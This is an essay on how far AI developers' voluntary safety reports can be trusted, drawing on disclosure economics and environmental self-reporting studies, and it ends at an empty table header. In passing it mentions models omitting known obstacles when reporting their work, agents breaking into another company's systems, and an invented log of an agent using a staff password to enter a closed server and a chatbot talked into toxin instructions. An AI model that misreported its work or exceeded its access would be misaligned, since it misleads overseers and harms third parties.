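# The reliability of AI developers' voluntary safety reports when developers resist being measured

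## What AI developers report about their own safety, and how they can resist being measured

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta write most of the public record on how safe their own systems are. They run the tests, keep the incident logs and decide what to publish. A self-report is a developer's own account of its safety practices, tests or incidents. The developer is the measured party, and the measurer is whoever collects, checks or publishes the information, such as a state agency, a university team or a nonprofit that grades developers. Much of this reporting is still voluntary, so a developer can leave things out, change the terms or stop reporting.

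Developers' voluntary safety reporting grew out of promises to governments. In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities and to report publicly on capabilities and limits. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor the promises. They scored the 16 signatories on public evidence, and the average was 53%. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers went further and promised to publish safety frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counts twelve that have done so. Legal requirements followed, with EU duties for providers of general-purpose models taking effect in August 2025 and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial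 Intelligence Act (SB 53) in January 2026. New York and Illinois have followed California's model. The California legislature justified its law in the statute by noting that the leading developers already published voluntarily, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026).

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks trigger which safeguards. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. Zhu describes these frameworks as having much the same structure: the developer sets thresholds of dangerous capability, commits to tests of whether a model has crossed one, and states what happens if it has.

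### Four channels

The best-known kind of self-report is the system card, sometimes called a model card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has chapters on training data, OpenAI's internal use of the models, their biological, chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, also has sections on tests by two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Cards can contain unflattering findings. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a close reading of the November card, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Each card covers one release, and readers need the developer's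 safety framework to interpret it. For example, OpenAI rated both new models "Critical" for cybersecurity, but only its Preparedness Framework explains what that rating commits the company to.

Developers also answer questions from outside. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, emailed a 35-question survey to nine of them in April 2026, asking about matters that public documents tend to skip, such as whistleblowing rules and the financial ties between a developer and its outside testers. One answer in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows what a survey can add. Asked about notifying governments of serious incidents, OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any external body. A reader of system cards would have had trouble finding that out, because a policy that does not exist leaves no document behind. (California law obliges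 OpenAI to report some incidents whatever its internal policy.)

Companies use a third channel to report how they have kept their pledges to governments. The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for advanced AI in 2023, and since February 2025 organisations have been able to report how they follow it by filling in a questionnaire, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. OpenAI made its first submission in April 2025, and its second and latest went online on 2 October 2026. The OECD publishes the answers in full and does not review, screen or verify them. The Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school have also made submissions. Analysts at Brookings, a US think tank, found that the flexible format attracts a wide range of organisations but makes their reports hard to compare.

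Finally, the law requires some reports. Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose in May 2026. In it, OpenAI promised to assign every new model a tier from one to three for each of four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year by releasing models without the promised assessments. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers. OpenAI replied that it is "confident" in its compliance, that the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its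 approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulation.

The channels overlap. According to the law firm ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* guide, a system card can satisfy SB 53's separate duty to publish a transparency report with each new model. A single card may therefore mix passages the law requires with passages the developer could drop next time. Other legal reports are never published. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses the private periodic reports that California, New York and the EU now expect on models a company uses in-house.

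### Who relies on these reports

Regulators use developers' safety reports by design. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind SB 53: companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. Index makers turn the same documents into scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists journalists, clients, consumers and investors among the people it is meant to support. Researchers extract data from the documents, as Zhu did with every public version of the twelve safety frameworks. Lawyers have begun to read them too. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn companies that anyone may now compare their compliance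 records with what they told investors or customers.

Readers of these reports often have no second source. An outsider can test a released product but cannot see a model that only staff use, a test the company ran and shelved, or a near miss contained within the company. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which covers 13 organisations, concludes that the public does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (September 2026) explains that, under US federal law, a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell anyone if no data leaked, no consumer was harmed and no investor had a stake in it.

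Outsiders can sometimes check what a developer reports. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had its own records of the incident. Employees sometimes talk, and some developers give outside evaluators access. But when an incident harms nobody outside the company, the developer writing the report is usually the only one who knows what happened.

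### True, complete, continuing

Anyone who leans on a self-report needs answers to three separate questions. Is it true? Is it complete? Will it continue?

Outsiders can challenge the truth of a report's statements when they have independent evidence to compare them with. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's judgement that its model Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds. He cited an estimate by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate referred to a different internal model, which Mowshowitz considers close enough in capability for the objection to stand. That difference leaves Anthropic some room to dispute the comparison.

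Completeness is harder to test because a report doesn't show what it leaves out. Selective disclosure means publishing true but favourable facts and omitting unfavourable ones, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to do this. Continuity is also uncertain, since a developer that publishes a good report one year may not do so the next. Wan and colleagues note that the developer AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

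An invented example shows how the answers come apart. Suppose a developer called Larkfield keeps this internal log for the first quarter of a year:

| Date | What happened | Time until staff noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | A coding agent deleted a customer's files | 10 minutes |
| 2 February | A user talked the chatbot into explaining how to make a toxin | 1 day |
| 20 February | An agent used a staff password to enter a server closed to it | 11 days |
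| 14 March | A faulty update switched off the monitoring of agents | 6 hours |

Larkfield publishes a report that describes the events of 9 January, 2 February and 14 March but omits the most worrying event of the quarter. A checker who tested the report line by line would find every sentence true, including the dates and times. To catch the omission, the checker would need the log or a person who knew about the server.

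Larkfield could instead publish a complete list of the four events but falsely state that staff noticed the stolen password "within hours". Or it could report all four correctly and then, from April, replace the quarterly log with one paragraph a year. The first report would be true and complete, but a customer who had built a monitoring scheme on it would have nothing to monitor in July.

### Forms of resistance

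Developers can resist measurement in ways that range from leaving a form blank to retaliating against the person who sent it. The list ranks these from mild to severe by how much each damages the measurement, not by motive, since a company may have a decent reason for several of them.

1. *Not answering.* Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI returned no survey to the Future of Life Institute in 2026; for xAI it was the first miss. A blank is at least plain to see, and the institute graded all four on public material.
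2. *Answering late.* The measurer waits, and the developer still gets credit for cooperating. The institute closed its evidence on 3 June, so an answer in July would have changed no grade. Lateness costs more with incidents, which is why California's law sets a limit of 15 days from discovery and New York's a limit of 72 hours.
3. *Narrowing the definition.* If Larkfield defines an incident as an event that affected a customer, the stolen password drops out of a report still headed "all incidents". Scope clauses matter this much in real pledges. The White House text of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, so a company behind the leaders promised nothing about its next model. The September text, for the second group of signatories, covered models more powerful than the company's own best.
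4. *Rewriting the pledge.* A developer edits its framework so that the old test no longer applies. Three quarters of the changes that Zhu traced between framework versions weakened or removed a commitment.
5. *Disputing the method.* This is often healthy. The makers of the Foundation Model Transparency Index sent companies their scores to rebut before publishing the first edition. It turns into resistance when a developer rejects every method on offer and supplies no data that would suit a better one.
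6. *Cutting off access.* A developer can close an outside tester's account or take documents down. Anthropic publishes a changelog for four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, but Zhu found the three earlier texts gone from the portal that hosts them, so nobody can check the changelog against them. That may be ordinary housekeeping. The effect on a reader is the same.
7. *Acting against the measurer.* A developer sues, demands a researcher's correspondence, complains to a funder or dismisses the employee who kept the log. One such act can discourage people who never dealt with the company.

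### Good reasons to withhold

Some secrecy protects the public, because a full account of how a company guards its model weights (the files that make up the trained model) would be most useful to a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may withhold details of these defences, and of how they detect theft by insiders, for security reasons. They add that a company may lack the authority to publish what it has shared with a government or another firm.

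Developers also cite trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. California's AB 2013 requires them to summarise their training data, and Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* describes the industry's complaint that too much detail would let competitors reconstruct a training strategy. SB 53 permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Privacy is the simplest reason for withholding information. An incident report may concern a user in distress or an employee under investigation, and the OECD tells organisations to leave personal and confidential information out of their submissions.

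A low score can also result from a bad measure. The White House commitments asked every signatory to secure its model weights, including companies that largely do not develop models. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment, some probably because it did not fit their business. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to a company's place in the supply chain.

Outsiders have difficulty telling whether a developer is withholding safety results for a good reason or a convenient one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, allows the company to redact or summarise its results "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". OpenAI itself decides when this is necessary. A developer with an honest reason can usually still say what kind of information it has withheld and why, and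 show the original to someone bound to secrecy. Wang and colleagues think most companies could publish somewhat more without harming their security, finances or reputation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has disclosed little about how its members share information. They agreed to tell one another about threats and dangerous capabilities, and in February 2026 the forum announced that they had done so, without naming the firms involved or the kinds of incident.

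## Working out when honest reporting pays

If a developer withholds a safety result and customers or regulators suspect the worst, it might have done better to publish. In 1981, Sanford Grossman applied this reasoning to sellers who know more than their buyers, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product. He can conceal any of them and be as vague as he likes, but he can't lie, because a demonstration or an advertising law would expose him. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable facts. The salesman then does best to reveal everything. In this process, called unravelling, nearly everyone discloses because people read silence as bad news.

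### How silence unravels

Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score, can prove it for free, and wants readers to think as well of it as possible. Readers start by assuming that a silent developer is average, at 50, so every developer above 50 publishes. The silent ones now all lie between 0 and 50, and readers who realise this lower their estimate of them to 25. Developers between 25 and 50 then have a reason to publish, which lowers the estimate to 12.5. The score above which developers publish halves each time and can only settle at zero. Developers and readers who can both follow this argument will reach that result without going through each step.

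Now suppose that publishing is as bad for a developer as losing 10 points, because it takes staff time or reveals secrets. The developer will publish only if its score is more than 10 points above the score readers would assume if it stayed silent.

| Round | Developers below this score stay silent (free to publish) | Developers below this score stay silent (publishing costs 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 |
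| 2 | 25 | 40 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 30 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 25 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 22.5 |
| End | 0 | 20 |

With the cost, the process stops at a score of 20. A developer with that score can publish and prove it, but after paying 10 it is left with 10. If it stays silent, readers assume it has the average score of a silent group ranging from 0 to 20, which is also 10. Any developer scoring below 20 does better to stay silent.

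All of this depends on readers working through the steps. If they keep assuming that every silent developer is a 50, the process stops in its first round and everyone below 60 stays silent. That includes the developers between 20 and 60, two fifths of this imaginary industry, who would have published if readers had been more suspicious.

### What stops it in practice

Robert Verrecchia, an accounting scholar, added disclosure costs to the theory in 1983. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, developers publish only when their score is at least twice the cost, so a cost of 50 would silence everybody. Silence is still a bad sign, because every silent developer scores lower than every developer that publishes, but it is less damning than in the version without costs. Readers rarely know the cost, however, and a developer has a motive to exaggerate it. If publishing really costs 10 points,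 sceptical readers will rate a silent developer at 10. If the developer persuades them, by citing trade secrets for example, that everyone in its position faces a cost of 40, they will expect silence from anyone below 80 and rate it at 40, which is 30 points higher. Such claims about cost may be true, but they are worth checking.

Readers may also doubt whether the developer has the information at all, a problem Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose publishing is free again, but 25 out of 100 developers never ran the safety test and readers can't tell which ones. Of the 75 that know their scores, the 25 that scored below about 33 can now hide among the untested. Those 25 average about 17, and the 25 untested developers would average 50 if tested, so the silent group as a whole averages about 33. A developer that scored 30 therefore gains by keeping quiet, and one that scored 40 gains by publishing.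 Unravelling stops at about 33 even though publishing is free and every reader is suspicious. This gives a developer that expects a poor result a reason to skip the test, or at least to leave people unsure whether it ran one.

This problem is severe for incident reports. Milgrom's result requires that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Readers of Larkfield's quarterly report had no way of knowing that an event was missing, whereas someone who knows that a standard test exists can notice a missing score.

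Some readers are also too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory in the laboratory. Participants acting as senders held private information and chose whether to disclose it to receivers, who then acted on the disclosure or the silence. The experimenters also asked both sides to state their beliefs, so that they could distinguish senders' mistakes about receivers from receivers' mistakes about silence. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and how much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react. Those expectations were correct on average, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

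That last condition should concern readers of safety reports. A laboratory experiment can give people repeated feedback, but a regulator or customer may learn what a silent developer was hiding years later, or never. Even a minority of trusting readers can weaken the incentive to publish. In the earlier example, where publishing lowers the developer's payoff by 10 points, suppose a quarter of readers treat silence as a score of 50 and the rest reason correctly. If the developer cares about its average standing with all of them, the cut-off for publishing rises from 20 to 36. If half are trusting, it rises to about 47. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. This advice suits any measure with a known list of questions, whether an AI developer has left an answer blank or a health plan has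 stopped reporting its quality scores.

### Owning up to an incident

When nobody outside the company knows that anything happened, nobody can infer anything from its silence. The developer then weighs the consequences of reporting against the risk of getting caught. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when people and firms will report their own violations to an enforcement authority, as when a factory reports a spill. Let *r* be what the firm pays if it reports, *p* the chance that the authority catches it if it doesn't, and *s* what it pays if caught. The firm reports when *r* is no greater than *p* times *s*.

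Kaplow and Shavell use this condition to design a scheme in which the authority sets the penalty for firms that confess equal to, or slightly below, the expected penalty for those that don't. Violations then cost firms as much as before, so deterrence stays the same, but the authority no longer has to investigate the firms that have come forward. Firms that dislike risk also benefit, because they face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

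Reporting an incident publicly can damage a developer's reputation, which raises the chance of detection needed for reporting to pay. Suppose a regulator fines developers 1 million dollars for hiding an incident but waives the fine for those that report. (The figure is invented; statutes set their own.) Suppose also that the developer loses 5 million in reputation if the news comes out, whether through its own report or through detection. A public report then costs 5 million and getting caught costs 6 million, so reporting pays only if the chance of detection is at least five sixths, or 83%. If the developer can instead report in confidence, it spends only 0.1 million on lawyers and staff time. Getting caught still costs 6 million, so reporting pays once the chance of detection reaches just under 2%.

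| Arrangement | Cost of reporting | Cost of getting caught | Reporting pays if detection is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report, no fine for hiding | $5m | $5m | 100% |
| Public report, $1m fine for hiding | $5m | $6m | 83% |
| Public report, $1m fine, and a cover-up doubles the lost reputation | $5m | $11m | 45% |
| Public report, $45m fine for hiding | $5m | $50m | 10% |
| Confidential report, $1m fine for hiding | $0.1m | $6m | 2% |

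The top row describes a purely voluntary scheme. With no fine and no extra reputational damage for a cover-up, a public report costs a developer as much as exposure does, so a self-interested developer will stay silent and hope not to be exposed. Larger fines help, but only gradually, because the developer loses the 5 million in reputation whether it reports publicly or is exposed. A regulator can waive the fine for a developer that reports, but it can't prevent the reputational damage from a public report. Confidential channels like those used in aviation are attractive mainly because they can avoid that damage.

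However, confidentiality also weakens a developer's incentive to prevent incidents. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, firms decide how careful to be based on the cheaper of two options, confessing or risking detection. At a 50% chance of detection, a hidden incident costs our developer an expected 3 million dollars. Once it can report for 0.1 million, an incident costs it almost nothing beyond the direct damage. The regulator can restore some of this incentive by charging for confidential reports. If the chance of detection is 10%, hiding an incident costs an expected 0.6 million, so the regulator could charge up to 0.5 million and still receive the report.

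The detection rate also depends on how often audits succeed, since an audit that looks in the right place can still miss the problem. Kaplow and Shavell multiply the chance of an examination by the chance that it succeeds. A regulator that examines half of all developers and misses three in ten of their violations has a detection rate of 35%, less than half the rate needed for the public report in the worked example.

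In their model every violator reports if the authority sets the penalties correctly. Real violators often don't, and Kaplow and Shavell offer three explanations:

- the discount for confessing may be too small;
- people may underestimate the chance or size of the penalty, or not realise that they did anything reportable, like a firm that doesn't know a chemical it uses is a regulated toxin;
- some people know from their own circumstances that nobody is likely to find out.

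They thought the discounts they saw in practice were often too modest. For AI developers, their point about circumstances seems the most awkward of the three. A developer can tell which of its incidents have witnesses. The chance of detection is high when its agents break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, but may be close to nil when an agent gets into a closed server on the developer's own premises. A developer that follows its incentives will publish the incidents that outsiders are likely to detect and keep the others to itself, so a public tally will overrepresent events that would have been discovered anyway.

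### When the threat of exposure makes firms quieter

Threatening to expose developers that publish only their good news could backfire, as *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) found it can for companies reporting on their environmental or social record. The paper defines greenwash as publishing positive information about that record without fully disclosing the negative, which is selective disclosure. In its model, a firm has two activities, and each succeeds or fails. The manager may or may not learn each outcome before he reports, and he can leave things out but can't lie. If he announces one success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates, and with some probability proves that he was hiding a failure and damages the firm.

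The result depends on what a manager does when he knows of one success and one failure. He can publish both, publish only the success, or publish nothing. Publishing nothing carries no penalty, because the activist punishes hypocrisy and leaves poor performers alone. Lyon and Maxwell based this assumption on real events. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists denounced BP, which advertised its efforts on global warming, but paid less attention to Exxon, a loud sceptic about climate change.

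Suppose the two activities are two safety tests. A pass adds 1 point to a developer's standing and a fail adds nothing. The developer has a 50% chance of knowing each result when it reports. Readers value an unseen result at its expected points, allowing for the chance that the developer is hiding a fail. When a hidden fail might be exposed, publishing only the pass carries an expected penalty of 1 point (the chance of getting caught times the points lost if caught). The table gives the value of each choice to a developer that has passed one test and failed the other.

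| Readers expect the developer to pass | Publish both | Publish only the pass, no threat | Publish only the pass, under threat | Publish nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of tests | 1.0 | 1.7 | at most 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 30% of tests | 1.0 | 1.2 | at most 0.3 | 0.4 |

Without a threat, both developers publish the pass and hide the fail. The threat makes the developer with the poor reputation publish both results, since silence would leave it with only 0.4. The developer with the good reputation now publishes neither. Readers already expected it to pass, so announcing the pass gains it little, and admitting the fail would hurt it more than saying nothing. The public no longer learns about this developer's pass, and the fail stays hidden.

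Lyon and Maxwell prove the general version, in which firms' behavior depends on the ratio of the expected penalty to the gap in value between a success and a failure. When that ratio is zero, every firm with a mixed record greenwashes. At ratios below one half, firms with poor prospects disclose everything, firms with excellent prospects disclose nothing, and those in the middle greenwash, because they gain both from announcing the success and from hiding the failure. Near the boundaries, firms mix their strategies. Once the ratio reaches 1, no firm greenwashes. Firms with a success rate below 1/(2 − θ) then publish everything and those with a higher rate publish nothing, where θ is the chance that the manager knows an outcome when he reports.

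The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to raise θ. When θ is 50%, the split comes at a success rate of 67%, which is why the developer that passes 80% of its tests stopped reporting. If θ rises to 90%, the split moves to 91%, and the same developer publishes both results because readers now doubt that it is unaware of them. Lyon and Maxwell therefore recommend pairing the threat of exposure with policies that push firms to install environmental management systems, which track a firm's impacts from day to day. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalents would be a required test programme or an incident log that outsiders know exists. Firms in the model would not choose to install such a system themselves, because they could no longer claim ignorance.

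The half of the theory about firms with poor prospects has decent support. Lyon and Maxwell cite Reid and Toffel (2009), a study of the Carbon Disclosure Project, in which investors press companies to publish their emissions. Shareholder resolutions were more effective at prompting disclosure from companies in environmentally sensitive industries, such as oil and utilities, than from other companies. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, major oil companies, including those that had spilled nothing, on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental matters. The support is thinner for the half about firms that "clam up", as Lyon and Maxwell put it. It comes mainly from interviews in which managers admitted that they avoided promoting their good works for fear of looking self-serving.

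*Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) cites contrary evidence from earlier research in which firms disclosed negative environmental information alongside the positive, and from studies in which greenwashing backfired when people judged it untruthful. Lyon and Maxwell's model can accommodate both findings, but a regulator can't use it to work out how common silent firms are. The model also assumes that the activist follows one fixed rule, and its results would change if the activist targeted silent firms as well.

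Even with these doubts, the amount a firm discloses is a poor guide to how well it performs. Strong performers more often have only good results to announce, but they are also more inclined to say nothing when their results are mixed. Lyon and Maxwell think this may be why some studies found that heavier polluters disclosed more environmental information, while another found that they disclosed less.

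### Whether leaders resist and challengers volunteer

On a podcast in 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, made a looser argument for a similar conclusion about firms at the top, and the blogger niplav (2023) collected examples. Habryka argued that people with high status in a community will resist a new measure of performance because they have an "asymmetric downside", meaning that they would lose status by scoring badly but gain none by scoring well. His own example was hospital staff who band together when someone tries to find out which of the hospital's doctors are better.

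One of niplav's cases is Ignaz Semmelweis, who compared two maternity clinics in nineteenth-century Vienna. About 10% of mothers died in one and 4% in the other. Semmelweis traced the difference to doctors and students who came to births from autopsies without washing their hands. Handwashing sharply reduced deaths, but the profession dismissed him. When a successor took over his later clinic in Pest, mortality rose sixfold to 6%, and the city's physicians held no inquiry. Status may well have played a part, since some doctors took offence at the idea that a gentleman's hands could be dirty. But Semmelweis also contradicted the medical theory of his day, so he would have met resistance even from doctors with nothing to lose. The other cases, which range from voting systems to software consultants who publish no track record, were also chosen to fit the argument, and niplav presents some of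 them as unchecked.

The argument that a leader "can only lose" from being measured assumes that rank is what counts, since nobody can rise above first place. Habryka leaves this condition partly implicit. Without it, if readers rate a developer at 90 and that is a fair estimate, a new test is as likely to help as to hurt, on average. But when a leader drops in rank, another developer moves up, so challengers should welcome measurement as much as leaders dread it. niplav gives an example from mixed martial arts. From the 1920s the Gracie family issued open challenges to fighters of other styles, and later the Ultimate Fighting Championship held tournaments with clear rules for winning. These contests created a new hierarchy alongside the old ones, and its fighters beat those from the old hierarchies whenever they met.

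AI developers don't fit this pattern neatly. Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute surveyed in 2026, the four that did not answer, including xAI and Mistral, are closer to challengers than to incumbents. OpenAI, which has far more standing to protect, did answer, even where the truth was unflattering. If the four expected to score badly, unravelling would explain this better than status does. So would limited staff time, since a company with a small policy staff may not want to spend days on a questionnaire. Nine companies are too few to decide between these explanations.

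Who controls the measurement may matter more. A leader risks little by volunteering to be measured if it writes its own answers and nobody checks them, as is the case with much of what AI developers have signed up to so far. Lyon and Maxwell report an example from the American electricity industry. Under a 1992 law, the Department of Energy invited companies to report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions and let them choose whether to report on the whole company or on single projects. Between 1995 and 2003, the utilities that volunteered reported reductions while their emissions rose, and the utilities that stayed out cut theirs.

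## Checking a safety report against independent evidence

Researchers could estimate the utilities' emissions without relying on what the companies told the registry, so they could show that emissions had risen. Anyone checking an AI developer's report also needs independent evidence, and usually has to look for it one claim at a time.

### A procedure

1. *Split the report into claims.* Each claim should be a single statement that could be true or false by itself. "We tested the model thoroughly and found it safe" contains at least two, and the checker has to replace "thoroughly" with something countable before going further.
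2. *Write down the evidence each claim needs.* It helps to do this before looking at what the developer has supplied, since people easily persuade themselves that the available evidence is enough. The note should include a result that would show the claim to be false.
3. *Look for a source the developer does not control.* The best ones are often records that somebody keeps for another purpose, such as a customer's logs or a form the company must file with another agency. An outside test of the released model also counts.
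4. *Record a verdict.* A claim is supported, unsupported or false. "Unsupported" means that the checker found no adequate evidence either way, and "false" means that good evidence contradicts the claim.

Step 3 takes some judgement, because outside testers vary in how independent they are. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the testers' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. METR discloses more than most. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, that developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to their models and let it use them for free, and that it sometimes tests models after release without the developer's involvement.

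Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer with the quarterly log, releases a model and makes four claims about it in the system card.

| Larkfield's claim | Evidence needed | What an outsider finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can solve at most 12% of a set of hacking tasks | A rerun of the tasks with good tools | A university team gets 45% from the released model | False |
| It gives skilled attackers no real help | A trial with skilled people, judged against a limit fixed in advance | No such trial or limit in public | Unsupported |
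| An outside firm tested it before release | Confirmation from the firm | The firm confirms this and adds that it had three days | Supported |
| No agent left the test environment | Network logs, or reports from the owners of other systems | Nobody has complained of a break-in | Unsupported |

The university's result refutes only Larkfield's claim about what the model can do. It doesn't show that Larkfield lied, because the company's staff may really have got 12%, with poor tools or only one attempt at each task. Counting the two unsupported claims as false would mean accusing Larkfield without evidence, but if the checker let them pass, any developer could get a clean result by publishing nothing that outsiders can test.

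Unsupported claims are common. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, where developers share models, and from 24 reports by HELM, a benchmarking project. About 38% were well supported, 20% were unsubstantiated, and the rest fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26% well supported and 28% unsubstantiated. These results may not apply to the largest developers' system cards, which are usually far longer than a typical card on Hugging Face.

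### When polluters report on themselves

Environmental researchers have been checking companies' reports against independent evidence for decades, partly because they can measure pollution without the polluter's help. The finding about the utilities comes from Kim and Lyon (2011), who compared the reductions that companies reported to the Department of Energy's registry with their actual emissions in *Strategic environmental disclosure*. They also found that taking part in the registry had no significant effect on how a company's carbon intensity changed over time.

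A company could honestly report a reduction while its total emissions rose, because the registry accepted reports on single projects. If a utility upgrades one plant and saves a million tons, then burns enough extra coal elsewhere to emit three million more, its report of a million-ton saving is still accurate. A checker therefore needs the company's total emissions. According to NRDC, an environmental campaign group, a hundred power companies had reported reductions from more than 450 projects by 1999, when the industry's annual carbon dioxide emissions were about 420 million tons, or a fifth, above their 1990 level.

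The utilities that volunteered tended to be large companies under strong regulatory pressure. Pressure from environmental groups made companies less likely to join, which is roughly what Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwash predicts for firms that fear exposure. The overall gap between reports and emissions combines errors in both directions. A follow-up study, *Greenwash vs. Brownwash* (Kim and Lyon, 2014), found that many participants overstated their reductions and many others understated them. *Brownwashing*, the University of Michigan's summary of the research, explains that growing companies and those seeking approval for new projects were more likely to exaggerate. In states that had deregulated the industry, companies with low profits were more likely to play down their progress, apparently because shareholders might object to the expense. A checker who looks only for exaggeration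 will therefore miss some errors.

The Toxics Release Inventory is a US government database in which more than 21,000 industrial facilities report the pollutants they release. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations measured by Environmental Protection Agency monitors. Plants reported large drops in emissions that the monitor readings did not always confirm. The comparison is rough because monitors also pick up pollution from other nearby sources.

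De Marchi and Hamilton therefore added a test that doesn't require matching plants to monitors. In many sets of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, low first digits are more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the expected share of numbers beginning with the digit *d* as log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is about 30% for 1, 18% for 2 and under 5% for 9. If the monitored concentrations of a chemical follow a similar pattern, the plants' reports of that chemical should too. A mismatch suggests that some plants are guessing, rounding or inventing their figures, but it doesn't show which plants or how inaccurate their figures are. The test might work on a database of thousands of incident or usage counts, but a system card with a few dozen percentages has far too few numbers.

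Errors in the inventory can also make a polluter look worse than it is. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, looked into emissions that appeared from the inventory to be dangerous and unpunished, and found that the figures were wrong.

The Chinese evidence has the cleanest design of the three. Chinese cities used to help report their own air quality to the central government, and from 2014 an automatic monitoring programme took over. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the different dates on which cities automated. For each of 654 comparisons, they looked for a sudden jump in the readings on the day of the switch, a method called regression discontinuity. Weather and factory output also change, but there is no reason to expect them to jump on that same day.

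After monitoring was automated, reported concentrations of PM10 (particles small enough to inhale) rose by 35% immediately and stayed up. If the automatic readings were right, the old reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution (35 parts in 135). According to the working-paper version, the gap was larger in poorer and more polluted cities, a pattern that wouldn't obviously appear if the new equipment simply read higher than the old. Residents also began searching online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the misreporting had led them to protect themselves too little.

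Even with automatic monitoring, a monitor that starts out independent can acquire reasons to please the government it measures. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) describes how six firms ran the Chinese stations from 2016, and lists 431 contracts between local governments and those same firms. Officials may also be able to choose when to measure. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) built a test for whether local governments skip air monitoring when they expect bad air, using the governments' own pollution alerts to infer their expectations. Someone reading a developer's incident log could similarly check whether gaps coincide with big releases or with the failure of a monitoring tool.

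### Columbia University's ranking figures

U.S. News & World Report ranks American universities, and 80% of a university's result depends on numerical data that the university collects itself. Columbia rose from 18th place in 1988 to joint second in the 2022 edition. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*, Thaddeus (2022) examined the figures behind that position one at a time. He was a mathematics professor at Columbia, but he worked largely from public data.

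| Measure | Columbia's figure for U.S. News | Thaddeus's estimate | Columbia's corrected figure, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
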